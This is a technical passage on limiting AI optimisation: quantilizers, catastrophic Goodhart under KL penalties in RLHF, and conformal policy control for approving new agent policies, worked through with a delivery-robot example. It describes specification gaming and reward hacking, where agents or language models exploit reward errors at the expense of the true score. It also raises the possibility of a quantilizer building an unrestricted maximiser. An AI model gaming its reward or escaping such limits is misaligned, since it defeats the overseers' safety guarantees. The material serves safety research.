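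Taylor also proved that no other rule offers a better guarantee of this kind. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, reproduces the theorem with a proof. Suppose we know only that the mean hidden cost under the reference policy is at most k. For any rule whose largest likelihood ratio is 1/q, the worst case is that the entire hidden cost belongs to the action with that ratio. The rule's mean hidden cost is then k/q, the same as the quantilizer's bound. Among all rules with ratios of at most 1/q, the q-quantilizer has the highest estimated utility, because it gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows.

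A rule that sometimes takes an action the reference policy never takes has no guarantee, because that action's hidden cost could be anything. Carey points out that this affects some common ways of combining imitation with optimisation. For example, an agent may choose the single action with the highest weighted sum of utility and similarity to the demonstrations. If the actions form a continuum, such as steering angles, the reference policy gives each exact action a probability of 0, so the agent's hidden cost has no bound.

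The cost guarantee requires that hidden costs are never negative. If some actions have hidden benefits of up to g, the reference policy's mean hidden cost may be low only because benefits offset harms, and a quantilizer might discard the beneficial actions. Carey's bound on the mean hidden cost is then k/q + (1/q − 1)g. With q = 10% and k = 0.5, the bound is 5 without hidden benefits and 14 with g = 1. If hidden benefits and costs can both be arbitrarily large, only copying the reference policy exactly gives a guarantee. If hidden costs have a known maximum but hidden benefits don't, either copying or plain maximisation gives the best guarantee, and a quantilizer with q between 0 and 100% gives a worse one.

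### Expected shortfall under a likelihood-ratio cap

A cap on likelihood ratios also bounds expected shortfall. Suppose that no outcome is more than B times as probable under the new policy as under the old one. Then

new ES at tail fraction ε ≤ old ES at tail fraction ε/B.

The bound follows from the dual form. Let P be the old loss distribution and Q the new one. The new expected shortfall is the largest mean of L under any distribution R whose likelihood ratio to Q is at most 1/ε. The ratio of R to P is the ratio of R to Q times the ratio of Q to P, which is at most B, so the product is at most B/ε. This is the cap in the dual form for P at tail fraction ε/B, so the mean of L under R is at most the old expected shortfall at that fraction.

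When the robot's injury rate on the short route rose from 1% to 2%, no outcome became more than twice as probable, so B = 2. The old worst 2.5% of trips contains 1% with injuries and 1.5% with damaged parcels:

old ES at 2.5% = (0.01 × 100 + 0.015 × 10) / 0.025 = 46.

This is exactly the new expected shortfall at 5%. The simpler rule, that the expected shortfall of a non-negative loss at most doubles, gives a bound of 56. The bound in terms of ε/B doesn't require non-negative losses or a known maximum loss.

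For a quantilizer, B is 1/q. If the reference policy is the robot that tosses a fair coin to choose its route, and the two routes are ranked by mean loss, a quantilizer with q = 50% always takes the short route. The coin-tossing robot's expected shortfall at 2.5% is (0.005 × 100 + 0.02 × 10) / 0.025 = 28, and the short route's at 5% is also 28. The quantilizer therefore breaks a limit of 20 on expected shortfall at 5%, which the reference policy meets. To stay within the limit, the designer must set B to at most 1.36, which means setting q to at least 73.5%. At those values the robot takes the short route 68% of the time, the same share that was best for a randomising robot under the Lagrangian.

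These examples assume that each action still leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so a cap on the actions' ratios also applies to the losses. The cap no longer applies to the losses if pedestrians or other parts of the environment respond to the new policy.

To use the bound, the designer also has to estimate losses in a smaller tail than the one in the limit. With ε = 5% and B = 10, the designer needs the old policy's expected shortfall at 0.5%, which depends on only 5 episodes in 1,000. At δ = 5%, Thomas and Learned-Miller's finite-sample bound on this shortfall improves on the maximum loss b only after about 60,000 episodes, compared with 600 for B = 1. A designer who chooses B from recorded episodes has to allow for this uncertainty.

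### Choosing the fraction

A smaller q raises the estimated utility and also the possible hidden cost. For the courier's four options, with a mean hidden cost k of at most 0.5, the figures are:

| q | Estimated utility | Largest mean hidden cost | Guaranteed utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 5% | 9 | 10 | −1 |

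The best guarantee is at q = 20%. An operator who watched only the estimated utility would see steady improvement as q fell to 5%, where the robot crosses the railway line on every trip. This is a serious practical objection to quantilizers, because lowering q appears to improve performance until the quantilizer suddenly fails. The designer can reduce the danger by first choosing the largest acceptable mean hidden cost, r, and then setting q = k/r. An r of 2 gives q = 25%.

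But that calculation is reliable only if k is accurate, and k concerns costs that the designer didn't think of or couldn't measure. If k is really 2, the guaranteed utility is 0.6 at q = 100%, 0.2 at 50% and −4 at 20%, so copying the courier is best. Even when k is unknown, the quantilizer's expected cost is guaranteed to be at most 1/q times the reference policy's mean cost. The method also doesn't require every trusted action to be safe, since harmful actions matter only in proportion to how often the reference policy takes them. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends strongly on the choice of reference distribution. If every high-scoring action in that distribution is harmful, no value of q gives a result that is both safe and better than copying.

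Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's explicit reward differed from its true score. In Mountain Car, the agent got reward for moving right instead of for reaching the finish quickly. In Hopper, a one-legged robot got reward for leaning forward instead of for moving forward and staying up. In Video Pinball, the reward was the game score, but the true score subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest explicit reward, selected from 901 runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball.

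In all three tasks, an agent trained to maximise the explicit reward did so at the expense of the true score, and the quantilizers had better true scores. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 1% also did much better than a plain imitator, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The theory's guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, because it was the only task in which the hidden cost was never negative. Carey suggests two sources of error that the theory leaves out: the demonstrations are only a sample of the reference policy, and the trained network only approximates the quantilizer.

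A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. If a designer can sample actions from the reference policy and score them, a close substitute is to draw n actions and take the best one. An action can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, so its probability of being chosen is at most n times its probability under the reference policy. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap and a slightly higher estimated utility. For example, if the reference policy's utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of four draws has a mean utility of 0.8, and a quantilizer with q = 25% has a mean of 0.875.

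### Why a limit on average divergence is weaker

Engineers who train language models usually limit a different quantity, the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to people's judgements of a language model's answers, then train the language model to maximise the reward this model predicts minus a penalty proportional to the divergence. They hope the reward model stays accurate as long as the answers stay similar to those it was trained on.

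If every likelihood ratio is at most B, the divergence, as an average of their logarithms, is at most ln B. The reverse doesn't hold, because a very large ratio adds little to the average if the action remains rare. Suppose that the reference policy causes a loss of a million once in a million episodes and otherwise loses nothing, and that a new policy does so once in a thousand episodes. The divergence is

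0.001 × ln(1,000) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.999999) = 0.0059.

The expected shortfall at ε = 5% rises from 20 to 20,000. When the robot's injury rate doubled, the divergence was 0.0039, two thirds of the divergence here, but the expected shortfall rose only from 28 to 46.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves in its first theorem that any KL limit above zero, however small, allows an arbitrarily large mean if the reference distribution is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−sx) for every s above 0. If such a reference distribution has a finite mean, then for any M and any κ above 0 there is another distribution whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the reference is below κ. The theorem holds for losses as well as rewards. Since expected shortfall is never below the mean, a KL limit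 alone does not bound the expected shortfall of a heavy-tailed loss.

The proof raises the total probability of values above a high threshold T to m/T, for some constant m, while keeping their relative frequencies the same. These values contribute at least m to the mean, however large T is. The divergence is roughly (m/T) × ln(m / (T × P(L > T))). Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than T, so the divergence approaches 0 as T increases.

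Take a Pareto distribution with tail index 2 and smallest loss 1. Its mean is 2 and its expected shortfall at ε = 5% is 8.9. With m = 100, the construction gives:

| Threshold T | Old probability above T | New probability above T | KL divergence | New ES at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 0.13 | about 4,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | about 4,000 |
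| 100 million | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in a million | 0.00002 | about 4,000 |

The likelihood ratio above the threshold is a million in the first row and ten billion in the last, so a cap on ratios would have ruled out all three policies. With a cap of B = 4, the expected shortfall of this loss could rise from 8.9 to at most 17.9.

The second theorem covers light-tailed distributions, such as the normal. For these, a limit on the divergence does limit the mean, which approaches its original value as the divergence approaches 0. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a divergence of κ can shift the mean by at most σ√(2κ).

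A known maximum loss b also restores a guarantee. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of κ shifts the probability of any event by at most √(κ/2), and Pariente and Indelman's inequality converts that limit into a bound on expected shortfall. For the robot's short route with b = 100, a divergence of 0.0001 over a whole episode gives a bound of 40.7 at ε = 5%. At a divergence of 0.005, the maximum shift is 5%, as large as the tail, and the bound equals b.

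### Errors in the reward model

Kwa and colleagues, who were mainly concerned with errors in rewards, write the predicted reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. They extend the first theorem to processes in which each action determines the next state and the reward depends only on the final state. A language model fits this description, since each word extends the text and the reward model scores the finished answer. If the error makes the predicted reward heavy-tailed while the true utility is light-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high predicted reward, almost no divergence from the original model, and hardly any gain in true utility. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

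They also proved that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution, then the mean true utility of the best policy grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. The result can fail without independence. Suppose that V has a standard normal distribution, and that the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is then light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V, but nearly all answers with extreme predicted rewards have V between −1 and 1, so their mean true utility approaches 0, the original average.

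The theorems prove that bad policies exist but don't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, divergence and reward would more likely rise together. They think catastrophic Goodhart is more likely when engineers hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once the predicted reward is large, the agent gains more by making its rare errors more extreme than by making those errors less frequent, even though its ordinary answers get worse.

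Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by examining two open ones, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. Starling's rewards for 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed, which suggests a light tail, but its rewards for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-reward sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 from the original model but gain only about 0.02 in mean reward, so exploiting that sequence would not be worthwhile. However, they could not search all possible sequences. Gao and colleagues had also found in earlier experiments that training against small reward models eventually lowers true utility. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and utility are not independent.

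Capping the reward can prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but this is dangerous when the tail matters. Kwa and colleagues note that a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

Heavy-tailed errors in estimated utility also affect quantilizers. Quantilizing is the same as keeping only the actions whose estimated utility exceeds a threshold, and a higher threshold means a smaller q. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the mean true utility of the selected actions returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. The agent then takes on more risk of hidden costs without gaining any true utility on average.

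El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied this kind of selection in more detail. In one of their examples, the true goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law with a standard deviation 1/256 that of the goal. As selection becomes stricter, the mean of the true goal first rises and then falls back to where it started. For such errors, they suggest selecting at least a fraction of roughly √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.99, this minimum is about 14%. Lowering it to 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

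El-Mhamdi and Hoang also constructed a case in which the tail of the error is heavier for worse outcomes. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but the mean of the true goal falls without limit as the selected fraction approaches 0. This is consistent with Taylor's theorem, because the bound k/q also grows without limit.

### Many decisions

Caps on likelihood ratios weaken quickly when an agent makes many decisions. If each step has a cap of 1.1, the cap for a 50-step episode is 1.1^50, or about 117. To keep the whole episode within B = 2, each step's cap can be at most about 1.014.

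MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, where the agent quantilizes afresh each time. Whether this matters depends on how harms combine. If a year's hidden cost is the sum of its daily costs, and each day's cost depends only on that day's action, a quantilizer with q = 25% still has at most four times the reference policy's mean cost. But an accident might happen only if the robot crosses the railway line on three particular days in a row. The courier crosses on all three days with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, and the quantilizer with probability 0.2³, or 1 in 125, which is 64 times as often.

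When visible losses add up across trips, the subadditivity of expected shortfall lets us add the bounds for each trip instead of multiplying the caps. If each of 50 trips has a cap of B = 2 relative to the short route, each trip's expected shortfall is at most 46, so the expected shortfall of their total is at most 50 × 46 = 2,300. Applying the ratio bound directly to the 50 trips together would require a cap of 2^50, about a quadrillion.

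The idea of quantilizing also extends to Markov decision processes. Instead of comparing the probabilities of whole episodes, the designer compares how much time two policies spend in each state, discounting later steps if necessary. Suppose that every state has a hidden cost that is never negative, with a mean of at most k under the reference policy. If the new policy spends at most B times as much time in any state as the reference policy does, its mean hidden cost is at most Bk. In the worst case, all the cost belongs to the state with the largest ratio, and the mean is exactly Bk. The best guarantee therefore comes from the policy that maximises

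mean reward − k × (largest ratio of time spent in any state).

Such a policy is called quantilal. There is no simple rule for constructing one by keeping a top fraction of states, because an agent may have to pass through other states to reach them. But if the process is finite and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming can find a quantilal policy in polynomial time, so the problem is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. If the weight given to later steps shrinks by a constant factor with each step, a policy that depends only on the current state is enough, although it may need to randomise.

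This guarantee covers the mean hidden cost but not its tail. Suppose that each episode lasts ten steps and the reference policy always spends exactly one of them in a dangerous lane, at a cost of 1 per step. A new policy spends all ten steps in the lane with probability 10% and otherwise avoids it for the whole episode. Both policies spend 10% of their time in the lane on average and have a mean loss of 1, but the expected shortfall at ε = 5% rises from 1 to 10 under the new policy.

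Including the remaining budget from Bäuerle and Ott's method in the state solves this problem for losses that the agent can observe. Every final state then corresponds to one total loss. Capping how much more often the agent reaches each final state than the reference policy does therefore caps the likelihood ratio of the total loss, and the bound on expected shortfall applies. In the example, the reference policy never reaches a final state with a loss of 10, so any finite cap would rule out the new policy.

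### Successors and limited optimisers

The guarantees hold only while the agent follows the rule. A quantilizer that improves its own software or builds another agent has no particular reason to preserve quantilization, and the new agent might be a maximiser. MIRI replies that building a maximiser is an effective way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize. If the reference policy rarely hands decisions to a maximiser, the quantilizer will rarely do so either.

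If the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of building a maximiser at each decision, a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance. That may be acceptable for one decision, but over 10,000 independent decisions at that rate the chance of at least one maximiser is 63%, and one may be enough to end the guarantee. The reply is also weaker if the reference policy imitates engineers who routinely write and run optimisation programs.

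Another objection is that a quantilizer is little more than an optimiser with a limit on the length of its instructions. Suppose the reference distribution covers all strategies that can be written as computer programs and favours short ones. A strategy of n bits then has a probability of roughly 2^(−n), so a quantilizer with q near 2^(−n) does about as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, the first 2^n or so entries in a long list of random draws from the reference distribution usually include a strategy from the top 2^(−n), and an optimiser can specify that strategy by its position in the list, using about n bits. Doubts about whether limiting an optimiser's output makes it safe therefore apply to quantilizers too.

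The equivalence is less worrying when the reference distribution is narrow. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 applies about 10 bits of selection. With a courier's habits as the reference distribution, it picks roughly the best of 1,024 trips that the courier might have made. But if the distribution covers all computer programs, it might pick a short program that itself searches for the best strategy, and the reference policy's observed losses would be little help in predicting what that program does.

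## Approving a new policy from an old policy's data

A designer who caps how far an agent may depart from a trusted policy still has to choose the cap. The trusted policy's recorded episodes can guide the choice, because the designer can reweight them to estimate a new policy's losses before deploying it.

### Reweighting old episodes

Statisticians call this importance weighting. Let w be the likelihood ratio of an episode's actions under the new policy relative to the old one. Then

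mean of L under the new policy = mean of w × L under the old policy.

The environment's probabilities cancel out of w, because a given action leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities under both policies. An agent can therefore compute w without knowing how the world will respond to an action. It only needs the probability that each candidate policy gives the action, which it knows exactly. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) build an approval method on this fact in *Conformal Policy Control*.

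Suppose the delivery robot has so far tossed a fair coin to choose its route. To estimate the mean loss of always taking the short route, the designer gives each short trip a weight of 2 and each long trip a weight of 0. Half the trips are short, and their mean loss is 1.4, so the weighted mean over all trips is 0.5 × 2 × 1.4 = 1.4, which is correct.

The estimate becomes erratic if the old robot took the short route only 1% of the time. Each short trip then has a weight of 100, and a record of 1,000 trips contains about ten of them. About 90% of such records contain no injury. In a record with one injury, that trip adds 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10 to the estimate. If the old robot never took the short route, every weight is 0, so the estimated mean loss is also 0, and the short route looks perfectly safe only because the data contain no trips on it.

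### Why the chosen candidate looks too safe

Choosing among several candidates adds another error. Suppose two policies both have a mean loss of 3, and their independent estimates are each equally likely to be 2 or 4. Both estimates are right on average, but a designer who picks the policy with the lower estimate sees a 2 three times out of four, so the chosen policy's estimate averages 2.5. More candidates make the error worse, as in the earlier search through ten test results.

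Smith and Winkler named this selection bias the optimizer's curse in 2006. Importance weighting makes the bias worse, because the policies that differ most from the old one have the largest weights and therefore the noisiest estimates. If such a policy has a mean loss of 4 but its estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 7, a designer comparing it with one of the policies above will choose it half the time. Prinster and colleagues point out that the error can also compound over several rounds of training, since an aggressive policy moves the agent away from situations where its estimates were reliable.

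### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos and colleagues published a way of making such a choice safely in 2024, called conformal risk control. It applies to systems with an adjustable setting for which more caution never increases the loss. Take n recorded cases, a maximum loss b and a target α for the mean loss. The designer picks the least cautious setting at which

(sum of the n recorded losses + b) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

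The extra b accounts for the next case, whose loss is still unknown. With 99 cases, b = 1 and α = 10%, the recorded losses can total at most 9.

Suppose a designer also knew the next case's losses and picked the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. If the cases are exchangeable (every order of them is equally probable), the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its mean loss at that setting is at most α. The real designer doesn't know the next case's loss and uses b instead. This can only make the chosen setting more cautious, and more caution never increases a loss, so the same guarantee holds.

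The last step fails if more caution can sometimes increase the loss. Prinster and colleagues therefore start at the safest setting, move towards less cautious ones, and stop before the first that fails the test. Even this search is not safe for every loss. They give a counterexample with three cases, shown here for α = 20 and b = 30:

| Setting | Loss in case 1 | Loss in case 2 | Loss in case 3 |
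|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Bold | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Boldest | 30 | 15 | 15 |

With two recorded cases, a setting passes if their losses add up to at most 30. If case 1 is next, every setting passes on cases 2 and 3, so the search ends at the boldest setting, where case 1 has a loss of 30. The search ends at the bold setting if case 2 is next, and at the cautious one if case 3 is next. The next case always has a loss of 30, above the target of 20, because the chosen setting depends so strongly on which case is missing from the record. The guarantees for the new search therefore include a penalty for that dependence.

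### Conformal Policy Control step by step

In Conformal Policy Control, the adjustable setting is how closely the agent follows its old policy. Suppose that a robot replaces the courier from the earlier example and that training has produced a policy with a strong liking for the railway line:

| Way across town | Courier | Trained policy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the railway line | 5% | 50% | 10 |
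| Through the market at a run | 15% | 30% | 2 |
| Through the market at a walk | 30% | 15% | 0.5 |
| Long route | 50% | 5% | 0.1 |

The designer first clips the ratios at a level h, giving each action the smaller of its probability under the trained policy and h times its probability under the courier. At h = 2, the actions get 10%, 30%, 15% and 5%. These add up to 60%, so the designer divides them by 0.6 to turn them into probabilities. The division also raises the largest ratio from 2 to 3.3, and the earlier bound on expected shortfall under a ratio cap must use the larger number.

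The search then goes through the levels from smallest to largest, trying the likelihood ratios that occur in the data. For each level it calculates

(sum of w × L over the recorded episodes + w_max × b) / (sum of w + w_max),

where w compares the clipped policy with the old one and w_max is the largest such ratio. The terms with w_max represent an unseen episode of the kind that the clipped policy favours most, with the worst possible loss. Let the loss be 1 for crossing the railway line and 0 otherwise, with a target of 20%. If the recorded trips match the courier's true habits, the search gives:

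| Level h | Share of trips over the railway | Largest ratio | Estimate from 100 trips | Estimate from 20 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 1 | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 1.7 | 9.8% | 15.4% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 3.3 | 19.4% | 28.6% |
| 10 | 50% | 10 | 54.5% | 66.7% |

The search returns h = 2 with 100 trips and h = 0.5 with 20. The smaller record gives a more cautious value because the unseen episode makes up a larger part of the average.

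The search has to start from the safe end because the risk need not rise steadily with h. The share of trips that run through the market is 15%, 25%, 50% and 30% at the four levels of h. If running were the dangerous action and the target were at most 35%, the trained policy would be acceptable at 30%, but the policy at h = 2 would not be at 50%, so the search would stop at h = 0.5.

Finally, the agent has to act according to the clipped policy. In a large space of actions, such as all possible texts, nobody can calculate the total by which to divide, but rejection sampling makes this unnecessary. At h = 2, the robot draws an action from the trained policy. It keeps a railway crossing with probability 2 × 5% / 50% = 20%, always keeps any other action, and draws again after a rejection. It keeps 60% of its draws overall. At h = 0.5 it would keep 30%, and drawing from the courier's habits instead,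 with a matching rule, would raise this to 60%. The designer can change the target later without retraining either policy.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Prinster and colleagues prove that the deployed policy satisfies

mean loss ≤ α + max(α, b − α) × s.

Here the instability s is the expected relative change in the chosen level h when the new episode replaces a recorded one. In the railway example, a change between 0.5 and 2 is a relative change of 3, because the difference of 1.5 is three times the smaller level. If one replacement in a hundred caused such a change and the others caused none, s would be 0.03 and the guarantee would be 20% + 80% × 0.03 = 22.4%.

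The proof uses the fact that multiplying h by some factor changes no action's probability by more than that factor. This holds for every pair of policies because of the way the clipping works, so the designer needs no assumption about how smoothly losses vary with actions. The theorem does require the following:

- The old policy's true mean loss is at most α.
- Every loss lies between 0 and a known maximum b.
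- The policies all give positive probability to the same actions. A designer can ensure this by mixing a little of the old policy into each new one.
- The old policy itself passes the test with the worst-case term included. If it fails on a particular record, the agent keeps using the old policy.
- The weights are exact, which requires knowing the probability that each policy gives to each action.
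- The episodes used for calibration play no part in training the new policy.
- The situations the agent meets keep the same distribution, and the environment keeps responding to each action in the same way.

The last assumption rules out pedestrians who change their habits because of the robot, a case that calls for performative calibration.

Exact weights are easy to calculate when all the recorded episodes come from one fixed policy, because they are the ordinary ratios. After several rounds of updates, each policy depends on data that earlier policies collected, which statisticians call feedback covariate shift. The exact weights then depend on every order in which the recorded episodes could have occurred, and 20 episodes have about 2.4 quintillion orders. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all past episodes as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies, an approximation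 their theorem doesn't cover.

### Three experiments

The first experiment tested the safe-to-aggressive search without a change of policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered medical questions, and GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims. The search chose a confidence cut-off below which the system dropped claims, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Raising the cut-off can increase this loss if the system drops true claims and keeps false ones. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the share of false claims stayed at or below every target tested, and the system kept at least as many true claims as competing methods did.

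In the second, a learner chose which records to add to its training data, and some records were off limits. The data covered robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. Conformal Policy Control held violations to the 20% target while the learner's prediction error fell, in some cases to below its level without control.

The third used a language model with 14 million parameters to improve sequences of 32 symbols, scored by artificial functions that imitate the design of biological molecules. Many sequences were infeasible, the equivalent of a protein that no cell can produce. The share of infeasible outputs quickly rose above 80% without control but stayed near the chosen target with it. Targets above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

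A target of 60% is reasonable when a violation wastes one evaluation, but results at that target are little evidence about an agent whose violations injure people. The second and third experiments also used approximate weights, so their results support the practical method but do not illustrate the theorem.

### From expected loss to expected shortfall

The theorem limits the mean of whatever number the designer supplies as the loss. Prinster and colleagues do not treat expected shortfall, but a bound on it follows from their theorem and the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. The derivation starts with a threshold t that the designer fixes before looking at the calibration episodes. Each episode then gets the score

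t + (L − t)+ / ε.

For any policy and any t, the mean of this score is at least the policy's expected shortfall. So if Conformal Policy Control keeps the mean score at or below c plus the stability term, expected shortfall also stays within that limit. Because t is the same for every calibration record, the bound also covers the pooled losses of all the policies the designer might have chosen given different records.

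Choosing the threshold from the calibration episodes would bring back selection bias. Any threshold chosen from separate data is valid, though a poor choice makes the bound loose.

The difficulty is the score's range. If L lies between 0 and b, the score runs from t to t + (b − t)/ε. For the robot with b = 100 and t = 3, the range is 97/0.05 = 1,940 at ε = 5% and 9,700 at ε = 1%. The worst-case term for the unseen episode is proportional to this range, so it grows as 1/ε.

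Suppose that the robot has recorded n coin-toss trips and wants to take the short route more often, under a limit of 20 at ε = 5%. If it takes the short route with probability p, its mean score is 3 + 25p, so the largest permitted share is again 68%. A short trip has weight 2p. If the record contains every loss in its true proportion, a share of at least 50% passes when

(25pn + 2p × 1,940) / (n + 2p) ≤ 17.

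| Recorded trips | Largest share of short trips that passes |
|---|---|
| 400 | None; even the coin toss fails |
| 1,000 | 58.9% |
| 10,000 | 67.0% |
| 100,000 | 67.9% |

These numbers look far better than the million or so trips that Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound needed to certify the short route under a limit of 30, but the guarantee is weaker because the theorem averages over all the records the designer might have collected. The stability term also grows with the range and is now (1,940 − 17) × s, so an instability of 1% adds about 19 to a limit of 20. The instability must be below about 0.05% to add no more than 1.

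Results from real records are unstable because they depend on few trips. A record of 1,000 coin-toss trips contains five injuries on average. If the other outcomes keep their true proportions, six injuries reduce the largest permitted share from 59% to 52%, and four raise it to 68%. Three raise it to 81%, and the true expected shortfall at that share is 23. About a quarter of such records contain three injuries or fewer.

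For agents that take many steps, one "action" in the theorem is a whole sequence of actions. The worst-case weight can then grow exponentially with the length of the episode, as the caps on likelihood ratios can, in addition to the factor 1/ε.

### A guarantee for the record at hand

A designer has only one record and may want assurance that it has not led to a dangerous choice. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) aims to guarantee that the chosen policy's mean loss exceeds α with probability at most δ. It also replaces the mixture approximation with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a table of action probabilities until each sums to 1. The last row then gives approximate weights that account for the order of the policies.

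To prevent selection bias, the method adds the same safety margin to every candidate's risk estimate. The ideal margin is large enough that, with probability 1 − δ, no candidate's true risk exceeds its estimate by more than the margin. The agent may deploy any candidate whose estimate plus margin is at most α, including the one with the highest reward among them. If no candidate qualifies, the agent uses a known safe policy.

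The margin has to be estimated from the data, using the Gaussian multiplier bootstrap. Each episode contributes its weight times the difference between its loss and the estimated mean. The bootstrap multiplies these contributions by random draws from a standard normal distribution, adds them up for each candidate, and records the largest sum. After many repetitions, the margin is the 1 − δ quantile of the recorded sums.

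This guarantee holds only in the limit of many episodes. It also requires a fixed, finite set of candidates, a minimum probability for every action, and past policies that stabilize suitably. With limited data, the method can fail more often than δ allows, as a calculation for a single unchanged policy shows. If a catastrophe with a loss of 1 has probability 0.4% and all other episodes lose nothing, about 1.8% of 1,000-episode records contain no catastrophe. For those records, the estimate is 0.1%, all of it from the worst-case term, and the margin at δ = 1% is about 0.23%. The resulting bound of 0.33% is below the true expected loss of 0.4%, so the method fails in about 1.8% of cases instead of the allowed 1%. Rare episodes matter even more when the expected-shortfall score replaces the loss.

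Guo and colleagues tested the method on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and safety questions that a language model could decline to answer. On all three, it had the lowest risk of the methods they compared and met its stated confidence level. The safety test used a fixed sequence of policies, so the data did not affect the policy. They also repeated the medical experiment with 1,000 random splits and δ = 20%. The search that Prinster and colleagues use discarded fewer true claims, but it kept the risk below the target in fewer than the required 80% of splits. Learn then Test, an older method with a finite-sample guarantee for independent data, met that requirement but was much more cautious.

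### Controllers without likelihood ratios

Many robots use deterministic controllers, which always give the same command in the same state. If two such controllers give different commands, the likelihood ratio is either zero or infinite, so reweighting is useless. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how much the outcome can change from one controller to the next.

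Some controllers predict the effect of each command with an imperfect model and allow for errors up to a margin r. An engineer can record each run's largest error and set r so that 90% of the runs stay within it. But changing r changes the controller, which then visits different states, where the model makes different errors.

A safety margin calibrated on an old policy's data can fail in every run under a new policy. In one example, a vehicle starts at a position x between 0 and 1 and is safe as long as x does not fall below 0. The model predicts that a positive command raises x, but it actually lowers x. During calibration the command is always −0.3, so x rises and every run is safe. The errors recorded in these runs give a margin of 1.34. The new controller issues positive commands to keep the vehicle's predicted position that far from the unsafe region, and this drives the vehicle below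 0 in every run.

The remedy is to pay for each change of controller in advance. Let q be the margin that the latest runs call for, and suppose that changing the margin from r to r′ changes the largest error in any run by at most κ × |r′ − r|. The new margin is then safe if

r′ ≥ q + κ × |r′ − r|.

With r = 2 and κ = 0.3, a measured q of 2.5 requires a new margin of 2.71, and a q of 1.5 allows a reduction to 1.62 but not to 1.5. With probability at least 1 − δ over the recorded runs, the next controller stays within its margin in at least 90% of runs. This guarantee holds for a finite number of runs because q is a quantile of the recorded errors above the 90% level. With 200 runs and δ = 5%, q is the third-largest recorded error.

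The guarantee depends on κ, which the engineer has to derive from limits on how sharply the real system, the model and the controller can react. The general formula gives a κ that grows exponentially with the length of the run. The explicit update rule requires κ to be below 1, and the proof that the margins converge requires it to be below 1/3.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, using κ = 0.3. The error stayed within the margin in 99.8% of runs, against a target of 90%. That share fell to 87.2% without the allowance for the change of controller, and to 66.8% with a margin calibrated only once. All three versions avoided every collision, so the test shows that the allowance keeps the error bound valid but not that it prevents collisions.

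The same idea gives a bound on expected shortfall, using the monotonicity and translation properties. If changing the controller raises the loss by at most M from every starting point, it raises expected shortfall by at most M. This bound has no factor of 1/ε and requires no likelihood ratios. It works well for losses that change gradually, such as energy use or distance from a planned path. It is of little use for the robot in the market, because driving slightly faster can turn a near miss into an injury, which makes M about 100.

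## When the environment responds to the agent

Data from an old policy can support a new one only if the market responds to both policies in the same way. Pedestrians may grow careless as robots become common, and the injury rate then depends on how often the robot passes. The designer has to predict losses under market conditions that will exist only after the new policy is running.

### The distribution map

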